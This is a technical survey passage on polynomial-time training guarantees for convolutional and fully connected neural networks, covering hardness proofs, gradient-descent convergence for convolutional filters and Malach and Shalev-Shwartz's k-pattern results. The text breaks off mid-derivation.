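# Polynomial-time training guarantees for convolutional and fully connected neural networks

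## What a polynomial-time training guarantee says

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training means choosing the weights so that the network's outputs match the known correct outputs, or labels, for a set of examples. Simple step-by-step procedures usually give good results in practice. But training is intractable in theory, because for some sets of examples no known algorithm finds the best weights in reasonable time, even for a tiny network. A polynomial-time training guarantee is a theorem stating that a particular algorithm succeeds under certain conditions, with a bound on how long it takes.

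### Neurons and three kinds of network

A neuron takes a list of numbers $x = (x_1, \dots, x_n)$, multiplies each by a weight, adds the products and a constant $b$ (the bias), and applies a fixed function $\sigma$ (the activation) to the sum. Its output is $\sigma(w \cdot x + b)$, where $w$ is the list of weights. Most current theorems use the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, $\sigma(z) = \max(0, z)$, which keeps positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Older work used threshold neurons, which output one value when the sum passes a threshold and another otherwise.

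The simplest networks have one hidden layer, a row of neurons between the input and the output. In a fully connected network every hidden neuron receives the whole input. With $q$ hidden neurons the network computes

$$h(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{q} u_i \, \sigma\big(w^{(i)} \cdot x + b_i\big),$$

where the $u_i$ are the output weights. Malach and Shalev-Shwartz (2020), in *Computational Separation Between Convolutional and Fully-Connected Networks*, compare this design with two others. In a convolutional network each neuron receives only $k$ consecutive inputs, its receptive field, and the same $q$ sets of weights, the filters, apply at every position:

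$$h(x) = \sum_{j=1}^{n-k+1} u^{(j)} \cdot \sigma\big(W x_{[j]} + b\big).$$

Here $x_{[j]}$ is the patch of $k$ inputs that starts at position $j$, the matrix $W$ holds one filter per row, and $u^{(j)}$ holds the $q$ output weights for that position. A locally connected network keeps the small patches but drops the sharing, so each position has its own filters and biases:

$$h(x) = \sum_{j=1}^{n-k+1} u^{(j)} \cdot \sigma\big(W^{(j)} x_{[j]} + b^{(j)}\big).$$

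A convolutional network with 1,000-bit inputs, 10-bit patches and 100 filters has 991 patch positions and therefore 99,100 hidden neurons. A fully connected network with the same number of hidden neurons has far more parameters.

| Network | Weights and biases into the hidden layer | Output weights | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 99,199,100 | 99,100 | 99,298,200 |
| Locally connected | 1,090,100 | 99,100 | 1,189,200 |
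| Convolutional | 1,100 | 99,100 | 100,200 |

A fully connected network with only 100 hidden neurons also has 100,200 parameters, so the parameter count alone does not distinguish the designs. The designs differ in which weights are free and which inputs each weight multiplies.

### Loss, gradient descent and polynomial time

The unknown function $f$ that produces the labels is the target. A loss measures how far the network is from it, most often by the squared difference. The empirical loss is the average over the $m$ training examples, and the population loss is the average over the whole distribution $D$ of inputs:

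$$\hat L(w) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \big(h_w(x_i) - f(x_i)\big)^2, \qquad L(w) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\big[(h_w(x) - f(x))^2\big].$$

Someone with only a finite sample cannot compute the population loss. Many proofs use it anyway, because it has no sampling noise and sometimes has a simple formula. In *Globally Optimal Gradient Descent for a ConvNet with Gaussian Inputs*, Brutzkus and Globerson (2017) explicitly analyze the population loss and leave the finite-sample case to later work.

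Gradient descent starts from some initial weights, often random, and repeatedly moves them a little in the direction that lowers the loss fastest:

$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \eta \nabla L(w_t),$$

where $\eta$ is the step size. Stochastic gradient descent replaces the full gradient with the gradient on one example or a small random batch, which is cheaper and noisier. On a convex loss, one shaped like a bowl, the method is well understood. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, gives the standard result: if the curvature lies between $\alpha > 0$ and $B$ everywhere, a step size of $1/B$ shrinks the excess loss by a factor of at least $1 - \alpha/B$ at every step. Network losses are generally not convex in the weights. The gradient can vanish at a point that is nowhere near the best one, and a proof has to show why that does not happen or does not matter.

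In *Why ReLU?*, Doron-Arad and Mossel (2026) studied deep ReLU networks whose weights have finite precision, as they do on real hardware. Computing one exact gradient for these networks takes polynomial time, but deciding whether any weights reach a given loss is NP-complete (explained below). The difficulty is in how many steps the training method needs and what loss they reach, rather than in computing each step.

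"Polynomial time" means that the running time stays below some fixed power of the quantities that describe the problem. In *Efficient Algorithms for Learning Depth-2 Neural Networks with General ReLU Activations* (Awasthi, Tang and Vijayaraghavan, 2021), these quantities include the input dimension $n$, the number of hidden neurons $q$ and $1/\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is the desired error. Many bounds also depend on the permitted probability of failure. At $n = 1{,}000$, a running time of $n^3$ is a billion steps, while $2^n$ is about $10^{301}$. A running time of $n^{\log_2 n}$ is about $10^{30}$ steps, which is far smaller than $2^n$, but it still grows faster than every polynomial.

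A training guarantee can be polynomial in some quantities and exponential in others. In *Tight Hardness Results for Training Depth-2 ReLU Networks*, Goel, Klivans and colleagues (2020) give an algorithm that fits $q$ ReLU neurons with bounded weights to within $\varepsilon$ of the best loss. Its running time is $2^{O(q^5/\varepsilon^2)}$ times a polynomial in the dimension $n$ and the number of examples $m$, so it is exponential in the width and the accuracy. The bound that Awasthi and colleagues prove is polynomial in all of these, but it also contains the inverse of a number measuring how close the target's weight vectors are to being linearly dependent. That inverse can be enormous when the vectors are nearly dependent.

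### Fitting, predicting and recovering

A training guarantee means that the algorithm reaches low loss on the training examples. A learning guarantee means that it reaches low loss on new examples from the same distribution. A recovery guarantee applies when the target is itself a network, called the teacher, and means that the algorithm finds the teacher's weights. These guarantees are easy to confuse, but one can hold without another even when the inputs are only three bits long.

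Let each of the three bits be $+1$ or $-1$, and let the target be $x_1 x_2$. This is a parity, the product of a chosen set of bits, which equals $+1$ when an even number of them are $-1$. Suppose the training set contains four of the eight possible inputs, and the network has one ReLU neuron for each training example, with the example as its weights and $-2$ as its bias. The neuron for $(+1,+1,+1)$, for instance, computes $\max(0,\, x_1 + x_2 + x_3 - 2)$, which is 1 at that input and 0 at the other seven. If each neuron's output weight is its example's label, the network has zero training loss. On the four remaining inputs it outputs 0, as a network with no neurons would, although the correct answer is always $+1$ or $-1$.

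The same construction works for $n$ bits with a bias of $-(n-1)$. At 1,000 bits, a million neurons fit a million examples perfectly, and the network outputs 0 on all but about one in $10^{295}$ possible inputs. Writing down these weights takes polynomial time and requires no search.

Gradient methods can also fit the training data without predicting new data well. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, trained a fully connected network with three hidden layers of 512 neurons on CIFAR-10, a collection of small images in ten classes, after replacing the labels with random ones. The network reached 100% accuracy on the training images and 10.48% on new ones, where guessing gives 10%. With the true labels, the same network also reached 100% on the training images, but 52.39% on new ones. Attri and Guth (2026), in *Memorization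 in image classification*, trained 20 convolutional networks from different initial weights on one set of random labels. The networks agreed almost perfectly on the training images, but on unseen images they grew more confident while disagreeing more with one another, so the training set had not determined their predictions there.

If the sample is large enough, a network's training error is close to its true error, the error on new data. Malach and Shalev-Shwartz rely on a classical bound of this kind. For a one-hidden-layer ReLU network with $P$ parameters, a sample of order $(P \log P)/\varepsilon^2$ keeps the two errors within $\varepsilon$ of each other with high probability. A guarantee of low training error then implies low true error as well. Very wide networks often have more parameters than training examples, in which case the sample is too small for this bound and a guarantee on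 the true error needs a separate argument.

Recovery is the most demanding of the three goals. Close enough recovery implies good prediction, but the converse fails, for a reason Awasthi and colleagues describe. Suppose the inputs are independent standard Gaussian numbers and the teacher is $\max(0, x_1 + 100) + \max(0, x_2 + 100)$. The probability that either neuron is inactive is below $10^{-2000}$, so the teacher is in effect the linear function $x_1 + x_2 + 200$. Two neurons that each compute $\max(0, \tfrac12 x_1 + \tfrac12 x_2 + 100)$ give the same sum. No realistic number of examples can distinguish the two sets of weights, but either set predicts well. *Algorithms and SQ Lower Bounds for PAC Learning One-Hidden-Layer ReLU Networks* (2020) points out that estimating the weights is impossible without some assumption on the weight matrix, whereas polynomially many Gaussian examples contain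 enough information to predict the network's output with no such assumption, so the open question for prediction is how much computing time it needs.

### Why every guarantee needs a condition

The classical obstacle dates from the late 1980s. In *Training a 3-Node Neural Network is NP-Complete*, Blum and Rivest studied a network with $n$ binary inputs, two hidden threshold neurons and one threshold output neuron. They proved that it is NP-complete to decide, given a list of labelled examples whose length is proportional to $n$, whether any weights and thresholds get every label right. Solutions to NP-complete problems, which include the travelling salesman problem, are easy to check, and a polynomial-time algorithm for one of these problems would yield a polynomial-time algorithm for all of them. Most computer scientists believe that no such algorithm exists, which is the conjecture that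 P differs from NP.

Blum and Rivest's proof turns set splitting, a known NP-complete problem, into a training set. Given $n$ items and a list of subsets, the problem is to divide the items into two groups so that no listed subset falls entirely inside one group. Blum and Rivest label the all-zero input positive and every input with a single 1 negative. For each listed subset, they add a positive example with 1s at exactly that subset's positions. Six more examples, on three extra input bits, force the output neuron to output positive only when both hidden neurons do.

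Each hidden neuron acts as a plane that cuts some of the single-1 inputs off from the origin, and together the two planes must cut off all $n$. The items whose inputs the first plane cuts off form one group, and the rest form the other. If a listed subset lay wholly in one group, the weights of its items would add up so that the same plane also cut off the subset's example. That example is positive, so the fit would fail. Conversely, any valid split gives weights that fit, with each plane having weight $-1$ on the items in its own group and $n$ on the others. Weights that fit therefore exist exactly when a valid split exists.

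An algorithm that found the best weights for every architecture and every training set in polynomial time would thus solve set splitting, which is NP-complete. Unless P equals NP, the conditions of every positive theorem must exclude some cases.

The result is narrower than its reputation suggests, though. It concerns threshold neurons. Goel and colleagues could not see how to derive hardness for ReLU networks from it, so they proved that hardness separately. The result also concerns fitting examples with one prescribed network, and Blum and Rivest showed that switching to a different network can make the problem tractable. If the output neuron computes exclusive-or instead, training is still NP-complete when the inputs may take three values. But a single threshold neuron can classify any examples that the exclusive-or network can, provided its inputs also include all products of pairs of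 the original ones, and linear programming finds its weights in polynomial time.

A condition can restrict the architecture, the inputs, the target or the initial weights. Brand, Ganian and Rocton (2026), in *New Complexity-Theoretic Frontiers of Tractability for Neural Network Training*, restrict the architecture. They train ReLU networks of any fixed size to the exact optimum in polynomial time, provided each hidden neuron feeds at most one other neuron. Brutzkus and Globerson restrict the inputs. They prove that learning a small convolutional network with a single filter is NP-complete when the inputs are arbitrary, but that gradient descent learns it in polynomial time when the inputs are Gaussian. Awasthi and colleagues also assume Gaussian inputs, and they restrict the target by requiring the teacher's weight vectors to be linearly independent. Malach and Shalev-Shwartz restrict the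 initial weights, setting every filter entry to $+1/k$ or $-1/k$ and every output weight to zero.

A condition on the initial weights is not enough by itself to avoid Blum and Rivest's hardness theorem, which applies to every algorithm, however it computes its starting point. A guarantee with such a condition also needs one of the other conditions, unless it assumes a starting point already close to the solution, and in that case the starting point still has to be found.

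A more flexible network does not by itself make the conditions unnecessary. A fully connected network can represent any convolutional one by using one neuron for each filter at each position (99,100 in the example above) and setting every weight outside that neuron's patch to zero. *On the Computational Efficiency of Training Neural Networks* (Livni, Shalev-Shwartz and Shamir, 2014) shows more generally that any function of bits that a computer can evaluate in $T$ steps can be computed by a threshold network of depth about $T$ and size about $T^2$. Good weights therefore exist for almost anything one could want to learn, but the algorithm still has to find them.

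Gradient descent can fail to learn functions efficiently even when the network can represent them exactly. Parity is an example. The parity of $k$ bits depends only on their sum, alternating between $+1$ and $-1$ as the sum rises, and a hidden layer of $k + 1$ ReLU neurons can compute it exactly. But *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness* (Furman, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2026) explains that gradient descent cannot learn the class of all parities in polynomially many steps under the standard model, in which the algorithm receives only approximate averages over the data. Malach and Shalev-Shwartz build on the same weakness to find targets that gradient descent learns with a convolutional network but not with a fully connected one. If no efficient algorithm learns some class of targets, none learns a larger class that contains it, so a theorem about every target a network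 can represent gets harder to prove as the network gets more flexible.

### Five questions to put to a theorem

Two theorems that can both be summarized as "gradient descent trains a neural network in polynomial time" may have almost nothing in common. We can compare them by asking five questions.

1. Which architecture? The type of network matters, and so do its depth, its width and whether it may be larger than the target.
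2. Which inputs? A theorem may allow any distribution, or only Gaussian inputs, uniformly random bits or data points that keep a minimum distance from one another.
3. Which target? It may be arbitrary labels, a parity, a function of a few directions or a teacher network with well-behaved weights.
4. Which algorithm? Some theorems analyse ordinary gradient descent on all the weights. Others train one layer at a time, start from specially chosen weights or use no gradients at all.
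5. What cost? The answer should name the quantities in which the time and the number of examples are polynomial, and whether the result is fitting, prediction or recovery.

Brutzkus and Globerson's positive theorem covers a network that applies a single filter to non-overlapping patches and averages the ReLU outputs. The inputs are independent standard Gaussian variables, and the target is a teacher network of the same form with an unknown filter. Gradient descent on the population loss reaches the global minimum with high probability in polynomial time.

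## Learning one convolutional filter from Gaussian inputs

Brutzkus and Globerson can prove their theorem because the population loss of their network has an exact formula, simple enough to show every point where the gradient vanishes. The network cuts an input of $n$ numbers into $p$ patches $z_1, \dots, z_p$ of $k$ numbers each, with no overlap, and computes

$$f_w(x) = \frac{1}{p}\sum_{j=1}^{p} \max(0,\, w \cdot z_j).$$

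The teacher's filter is $w^*$. The algorithm trains a second copy of the network, the student, and has to find these $k$ weights.

### The loss in closed form

Expanding the squared difference between student and teacher gives one term for every pair of patches. Each term is the average product of two ReLU neurons, which is easy to compute for Gaussian inputs.

Suppose first that both neurons see the same patch. A standard Gaussian distribution looks the same from every direction, so rotating both filters together changes nothing, and the average can depend only on the filters' lengths and the angle $\theta$ between them. The formula, which Brutzkus and Globerson take from earlier work by Cho and Saul, is

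$$g(u,v) = \mathbb{E}\big[\max(0, u\cdot z)\max(0, v \cdot z)\big] = \frac{\|u\|\,\|v\|}{2\pi}\big(\sin\theta + (\pi - \theta)\cos\theta\big).$$

For a standard Gaussian input, the expected product of the outputs of two ReLU neurons with filters $u$ and $v$ is $\|u\|^2/2$ if the filters are identical and $\|u\|\|v\|/(2\pi)$ if they are at right angles. It is 0 if the filters point in opposite directions, because the two neurons are then never active together.

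If the neurons see different patches, their inputs have no numbers in common and are independent. The average of the product is then the product of the averages, and a ReLU neuron with filter $w$ has the average output $\|w\|/\sqrt{2\pi}$. Adding up all the pairs gives

$$L(w) = \frac{1}{p}\Big[\tfrac12\|w\|^2 + \tfrac12\|w^*\|^2 - 2g(w,w^*)\Big] + \frac{p-1}{2\pi p}\big(\|w\| - \|w^*\|\big)^2.$$

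The first term comes from pairing each patch with itself, and the second from the $p(p-1)$ pairs of different patches. Only the first term depends on the filter's direction.

With two patches and filters of length 1, the second term is zero and the loss is $\tfrac12 - g(w,w^*)$.

| Student's filter | $g(w,w^*)$ | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Equal to the teacher's | 0.5 | 0 |
| At right angles to it | 0.159 | 0.341 |
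| Opposite to it | 0 | 0.5 |

The last row is easy to check by hand. Since $\max(0,t) - \max(0,-t) = t$, the error of a student with the opposite filter is the average of two independent standard Gaussian variables, and the mean square of that average is ½.

### Why gradient descent reaches the teacher

With two or more patches, the loss has three special points. It has a local maximum at $w = 0$, where it also has a kink, and a unique global minimum at $w = w^*$. The third is a saddle point at

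$$w = -\frac{p-1}{p+\pi-1}\,w^*.$$

For two patches this is about $-0.24\,w^*$, with a loss of 0.310. Changing the length of the filter there raises the loss. Turning the filter towards the teacher lowers the loss, but only with the cube of the angle, so the second derivative in those directions is zero. General theorems about escaping saddle points need a negative second derivative in some direction, so they do not apply, and Brutzkus and Globerson had to analyze the path of gradient descent directly.

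The formula for $g$ makes that possible. If the step size $\eta$ is below 1, a step of gradient descent has the form

$$w_{t+1} = c_t\, w_t + \frac{\eta(\pi - \theta_t)}{\pi p}\, w^*, \qquad c_t > 0,$$

where $\theta_t$ is the current angle between the two filters. Every step adds a positive multiple of the teacher's filter, so the angle shrinks every time. A student that does not start exactly opposite the teacher therefore never converges to the saddle point. A longer argument shows that the filter's length also stays away from zero. On the remaining path the gradient changes smoothly, and a standard result says that it must become small. Away from the two bad points, a small gradient means that $w$ is close to $w^*$.

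The theorem assumes that the teacher and the random starting filter both have length 1. For small enough $\varepsilon$ and a suitable step size, gradient descent reaches a loss of order $\varepsilon$ within order $1/\varepsilon^2$ steps, with probability at least $1 - \delta$. The order notation hides a factor of $n$ in the loss bound, and the step count also depends on $p$ and $\delta$. The failure probability $\delta$ accounts for starting filters that point almost exactly opposite the teacher.

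### The same network with arbitrary inputs

Brutzkus and Globerson prove that training this network is NP-complete for arbitrary inputs by extending Blum and Rivest's set-splitting argument from two groups to $p$. Their version of the problem has $s$ items and at most $(p-1)s$ listed subsets.

Because the weights are shared, a single filter has to encode all the groups. The proof uses a filter with $ps$ weights, one block of $s$ weights for each group, and inputs whose $l$-th patch is zero outside block $l$. The $l$-th patch is then multiplied only by the weights in block $l$, so the filter behaves like $p$ separate neurons. Each item becomes a training input with label $1/p$ and a 1 at that item's position in each block. Each listed subset becomes an input with label 0 and 1s at all its items' positions.

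Given a valid split, a filter fits the data perfectly if each group's block gives the group's own items weight 1 and all other items weight $-s$. An item then activates only its own group's neuron, so the average output is $1/p$. For a listed subset, every block has at least one item from outside that group, whose weight of $-s$ outweighs the other items, so no neuron is active. Conversely, any filter with a mean squared error below $1/(4p^5s)$ yields a valid split when each item is assigned to a group whose block gives it a weight above $1/(2p)$. Finding even an approximately optimal filter is therefore NP-complete.

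Brutzkus and Globerson also trained networks on both kinds of input. They turned a splitting problem with 40 items and 760 subsets into 800 training examples, and used the filter that solves it to label 800 Gaussian inputs. AdaGrad, a variant of gradient descent that adapts the step size for each weight, recovered the filter from the Gaussian data. It got stuck on the splitting-problem data at a loss of about 0.06, compared with around 0.1 for a filter of zeros.

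### Inputs that are not Gaussian

Inputs do not have to be Gaussian for gradient descent to work. Du, Lee and Tian (2017), in *When is a Convolutional Filter Easy To Learn?*, analyse plain gradient descent and its stochastic version with no formula for the loss at all. For a single neuron, the gradient of half the squared loss is

$$A\,(w - w^*) + B\,w,$$

where $A$ is the average of $zz^\top$ over the inputs that activate both student and teacher (counting all other inputs as zero), and $B$ is the same average over inputs that activate only the student. The definition of the ReLU is enough to show that this gradient never has a negative inner product with $w - w^*$. A small step downhill therefore does not lead away from the teacher. If the inputs that activate both neurons also vary in every direction, the distance shrinks by a constant factor or better at each step.

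Inputs with several patches complicate this, because one patch can activate both the student's and the teacher's filters while another activates only one of them, and the interaction can push the student in the wrong direction. The theorem requires the variation in the data to exceed six times a bound on these interactions. Du and colleagues show that this condition is easier to meet when the patches of an input are nearly parallel to one another and few patches are nearly at right angles to the teacher's filter. A random start then works with probability above ¼, so a few restarts are enough.

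The Gaussian theorem is not a special case of this example, because long independent Gaussian patches are nearly orthogonal, not nearly parallel. Neighbouring patches of a photograph are more likely to fit the example. Goel, Klivans and Meka (2018) object in *Learning One Convolutional Layer with Overlapping Patches* that it is unclear which combinations of patches and distributions satisfy the general condition.

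Du and colleagues also used a known filter to label MNIST images of handwritten digits, then trained a student on them. Stochastic gradient descent reached nearly zero loss but often found a different filter. They attribute this to the images varying in only a few directions, so that many filters give the same outputs on them. Filters on the line between the learned and true filters also had low loss, which is consistent with that explanation.

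### Overlapping patches

Gradient descent can fail when the filter's patches overlap, even with Gaussian inputs. Brutzkus and Globerson give an example with a two-weight filter that moves along the input one position at a time. The teacher's filter is proportional to $(-1, 1)$, so it responds when the input rises between adjacent positions. If the student starts with a positive first weight and a negative second weight, it keeps those signs at every step (for step sizes below ⅓) and never reaches the teacher. A random start has these signs with probability ¼.

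The opposite filter is a trap because its output is close to the teacher's. The teacher computes the average rise along the input, and the opposite filter computes the average fall. The total rise minus the total fall equals the last number minus the first, however long the input is. With $p$ patches and filters of norm 1, the opposite filter therefore has a loss of $1/p^2$, compared with $1/p$ when the patches do not overlap. With four patches, the best loss in the trapped region is 0.058, while a network that always outputs 0 has a loss of 0.205.

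Restarting helps in practice. Brutzkus and Globerson tested more than 1,200 teachers with various filter sizes and overlaps, and estimated that a random start reached the global minimum with probability at least 1/17 in every case. At that rate, about 50 restarts give a 95% chance of success. They left a proof to later work.

Goel and colleagues prove a guarantee for overlapping patches by changing the algorithm. Stochastic gradient descent on one example $(x,y)$ adjusts the filter using only the patches on which the student's neuron is active. Their method, Convotron, uses all of them:

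$$w_{t+1} = w_t + \eta\,\big(y - f_{w_t}(x)\big)\sum_{j=1}^{p} z_j.$$

Convotron needs a symmetric distribution, in which $x$ and $-x$ are equally likely. The network's outputs on $x$ and $-x$ differ by $\frac1p\sum_j w\cdot z_j$, which is linear in the filter $w$. Averaged over a symmetric distribution, the Convotron update is therefore half what it would be for the same network without the ReLU. Learning that linear network is a convex problem, so there are no bad local minima and Convotron can start from $w = 0$.

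The remaining condition is that the sum of the patches varies in every direction. In the example above, this sum has variance 1 along the teacher's direction $(-1,1)$ and $2p-1$ along $(1,1)$, so Convotron may learn the teacher's direction slowly, but it does not get stuck. Goel and colleagues show that the condition holds for the regular one- and two-dimensional patch grids common in computer vision if the inputs themselves vary in every direction. The method works from individual examples and tolerates zero-mean label noise.

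Experiments compared Convotron with stochastic gradient descent on a few small problems, using 50 random starts for each step size. For the filter $(1,-1,1,-1)$, scaled to length 1, stochastic gradient descent succeeded in a small range of step sizes and failed in as many as nearly half of the runs outside it. Convotron always succeeded once the step size was small enough.

The same paper shows how much the original assumptions simplify the problem. If the input distribution is symmetric and its coordinates are uncorrelated with equal variance, as in the Gaussian case, updating along a single patch that overlaps no other is enough to recover the filter, however the other patches overlap.

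### An unknown output layer

All the networks so far average their neurons with equal, known weights. Du, Lee and colleagues (2017), in *Gradient Descent Learns One-hidden-layer CNN*, return to Gaussian inputs and non-overlapping patches but make the output weights unknown as well:

$$f(x) = \sum_{j=1}^{p} a_j \max(0,\, w\cdot z_j).$$

Doubling $w$ and halving every $a_j$ leaves this function unchanged. The algorithm removes this ambiguity with weight normalisation, training a vector $v$ and using $v/\|v\|$ as the filter. It is otherwise ordinary gradient descent on the population loss, applied to $v$ and $a$ together.

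Each step turns the filter towards the teacher's while $a \cdot a^*$ is positive and away from it while $a \cdot a^*$ is negative, where $a^*$ holds the teacher's output weights. Du and colleagues prove that if $v$ and $a$ are drawn at random, at least one of the four starting points $(\pm v, \pm a)$ leads to the teacher in polynomial time. The right size for the random output weights depends on the unknown teacher, so they suggest halving it until a run succeeds. Progress is slow at first, because a random filter is nearly at right angles to the teacher's, and speeds up once the angle has shrunk.

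Some of the other combinations can end in a spurious local minimum, a point that is the best in its neighbourhood but not overall. If the teacher's output weights sum to zero, this minimum has the negative of the teacher's filter and output weights of about $-0.47\,a^*$. A ReLU is the sum of a linear term and an absolute-value term, $\max(0,t) = \tfrac12 t + \tfrac12|t|$. Reversing the signs of both layers gives $-\max(0,-t) = \tfrac12 t - \tfrac12 |t|$, which has the correct linear term but the wrong sign on the absolute-value term. At this minimum, 78% of the variance in the labels remains unexplained.

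How often gradient descent reaches the global minimum depends on how much the teacher's output weights cancel out. Du and colleagues measured this cancellation by the ratio $(\sum_j a^*_j)^2/\|a^*\|^2$ and ran 5,000 random starts for each setting. With 25 patches, the success rate rose from 50% at ratio 0 to 73% at ratio 4 and 100% at ratio 9. With 100 patches, the success rate was 63% at ratio 9 and 90% at ratio 25. Equal output weights give the largest possible ratio, which is the number of patches $p$, so the averaging network that Brutzkus and Globerson studied is the most favourable case.

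*Towards Understanding the Importance of Noise in Training Neural Networks* (2019) later proved that gradient descent with added random noise can escape this network's spurious minimum. Large noise in the early steps effectively smooths the loss surface until that minimum disappears.

Du and Goel (2018), in *Improved Learning of One-hidden-layer Convolutional Neural Networks with Overlaps*, allow both overlapping patches and unknown output weights. The inputs must be symmetric and bounded, with uncorrelated coordinates of equal variance. The filter must move by more than half its length at a time, so that the middle part of each patch overlaps no other patch. For example, a filter of length 3 can move two positions at a time. The algorithm first uses noisy gradient steps to learn the output weights and this middle part of the filter, up to a common sign. It then runs Convotron once for each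 sign and keeps whichever network has the lower error on fresh examples.

### Several filters

*Learning Non-overlapping Convolutional Neural Networks with Multiple Kernels* (Zhong, Song and Dhillon, 2017) keeps Gaussian inputs and non-overlapping patches but allows $q$ filters, with $q$ at most the patch length. The output is the unweighted sum of all the neurons, so there are no output weights to learn. The paper shows that the loss curves upwards in every direction near the teacher's filters, so gradient descent converges quickly when it starts nearby.

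A separate procedure finds the starting point for gradient descent. It multiplies each example's label by cubic expressions in the coordinates of a patch, then averages the products over the examples. For Gaussian inputs, the result is a three-way table of numbers (a tensor) equal to a weighted sum of simple tensors, one per filter. A known decomposition method recovers the filters' approximate directions from this sum. Gradient descent then refines these estimates, using a fresh batch of examples at every step.

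The full guarantee requires an activation with a bounded second derivative, such as the sigmoid, a smooth version of the threshold, so it does not cover the ReLU. For the ReLU, Zhong and colleagues prove only the result about curvature near the teacher. The bound on running time can also grow exponentially with the number of filters. It is polynomial in that number and in a quantity $\lambda$, which depends on the filter matrix's singular values (its stretching factors in different directions). $\lambda$ is the product of the ratios of each singular value to the smallest one. If there are 11 filters and ten of the singular values are twice the smallest, $\lambda$ is $2^{10} = 1{,}024$, and it doubles with each further filter of this kind.

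In a small simulation with two filters of five weights each and a squared ReLU, gradient descent converged to the global minimum from several random starts and without fresh batches, which the theorem does not explain.

### Algorithms and costs compared

Only two of these guarantees cover plain gradient descent. The table gives the dependence on the error $\varepsilon$ and omits the other polynomial factors. Some papers measure the error by the loss, and others by the distance to the teacher's weights.

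| Change to the original setting | Source | What the algorithm sees | Algorithm | Steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Brutzkus and Globerson | Population loss | Plain gradient descent | $1/\varepsilon^2$ |
| Inputs not Gaussian | Du and colleagues | Population loss, or noisy gradients | Plain or stochastic gradient descent | $\log(1/\varepsilon)$, or $(1/\varepsilon^2)\log(1/\varepsilon)$ |
| Overlapping patches | Goel and colleagues | Single examples | Convotron | $\log(1/\varepsilon)$, or $(1/\varepsilon)\log(1/\varepsilon)$ with noisy labels |
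| Unknown output weights | Du and colleagues | Population loss | Gradient descent with weight normalisation, up to four sign choices | A slow first phase, then $\log(1/\varepsilon)$ |
| Overlap and unknown output weights | Du and Goel | Single examples | Three-stage method | Polynomial in $1/\varepsilon$ |
| Several filters, smooth activation | Zhong and colleagues | Fresh batches | Tensor method, then gradient descent | $\log(1/\varepsilon)$ |

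Cao and Gu (2019), in *Tight Sample Complexity of Learning One-hidden-layer Convolutional Neural Networks*, also assume non-overlapping patches, but they use a finite sample instead of the population loss and allow a broad class of increasing activations rather than only the ReLU. Their method, approximate gradient descent, starts from random weights and converges to the teacher's parameters up to statistical error. The number of examples it needs matches a lower bound that holds even for linear networks. Like every other result in this line, theirs assumes that the teacher has the same architecture as the student and only one hidden layer.

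## Short local patterns: what convolutional networks learn and fully connected ones miss

Malach and Shalev-Shwartz drop both the Gaussian inputs and the teacher network. Their inputs are strings of $n$ bits, each $+1$ or $-1$, and the label depends on $k$ consecutive bits:

$$f(x) = g(x_{[j^*]}), \qquad g: \{\pm1\}^k \to \{\pm 1\}.$$

The learner knows neither the position $j^*$ nor the rule $g$, which can be a majority vote, a parity or an arbitrary table with $2^k$ entries. Such a target is called a $k$-pattern. Any method needs about $2^k$ examples to learn an arbitrary table, because the labels of the patterns it has seen don't determine the label of a new one. Learning can therefore take time polynomial in $n$ only if $k$ is at most of order $\log n$.

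They prove that gradient descent on a convolutional network with one hidden layer learns patterns of this length in polynomial time. They also argue that gradient descent fails on some of these patterns when the network is fully connected and of polynomial size.

A special-purpose program could easily solve the problem. With ten consecutive relevant bits out of 1,000, it could check the 991 possible positions and discard any where two examples had the same ten bits but different labels. The theorems are interesting because they compare architectures under the same general-purpose training method.

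### Random filters that cover every pattern

Each position has its own output weights, which start at zero. The filter entries start at $\pm1/k$ at random, and the bias starts at $1/k - 1$. For $k = 3$, the entries are $\pm\tfrac13$ and the bias is $-\tfrac23$. With these values, a neuron's output depends only on how many of the patch's bits agree in sign with the filter.

| Bits that agree | Weighted sum | After adding the bias | After the ReLU |
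|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | $1$ | $\tfrac13$ | $\tfrac13$ |
| 2 | $\tfrac13$ | $-\tfrac13$ | $0$ |
| 1 | $-\tfrac13$ | $-1$ | $0$ |
| 0 | $-1$ | $-\tfrac53$ | $0$ |

Each neuron detects exactly one pattern. For example, the neuron with filter $(\tfrac13, -\tfrac13, \tfrac13)$ outputs $\tfrac13$ on the patch $(+1,-1,+1)$ and 0 on the other seven. For general $k$, the sum is $1/k$ for a perfect match and $-1/k$ when one entry disagrees.

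If the filters include all eight patterns, the target is a linear function of the hidden neurons' outputs. At position $j^*$, the filter that detects pattern $z$ has output weight $3g(z)$, and the weights at all other positions are zero. For the parity of three bits, four of the weights at $j^*$ are $+3$ and four are $-3$. Any other rule $g$ also works, with different signs.

A random filter detects a given pattern with probability $2^{-k}$, so a wide enough network covers them all by chance. With

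$$q > 2^{k+3}\ln(2^k/\delta)$$

filters, every pattern gets at least half of its expected share with probability $1-\delta$. For $\delta = 0.01$ this means 428 filters for three bits and about 94,500 for ten. When several filters detect the same pattern, they can divide the output weight among themselves, so wider networks need smaller weights.

### Training both layers

Malach and Shalev-Shwartz use the hinge loss, $\max(0, 1 - f(x)h(x))$, which is zero when the output has the right sign and a magnitude of at least 1. This loss is convex in the output weights if the filters are fixed, and gradient descent would then find good weights. But gradient descent also changes the filters, and the loss is not convex in both layers together.

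The proof gets around this by showing that the filters barely move. The gradient on a filter is proportional to the output weights, which start at zero, so the filters can only start moving once the output weights have grown. After $T$ steps of size $\eta$ they have moved by at most $c\,\eta^2T^2n\sqrt{qk}$ in total, where $c$ bounds the activation's output. (The theorem requires a bounded activation, such as a ReLU clipped at 1.)

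At each step, then, the output weights face a convex loss that differs slightly from the previous one. A standard theorem about gradient descent on a changing sequence of convex losses applies here. It bounds the average loss over the run in terms of the loss that any fixed choice of output weights would have had, and the perfect weights constructed above are one such choice. With step size $\sqrt{n/q}\,/\,T$, the average loss is at most

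$$\frac{2c\,N(kn)^2}{q} + \frac{2(kN)^2}{\sqrt{nq}} + \frac{c^2 n\sqrt{nq}}{T},$$

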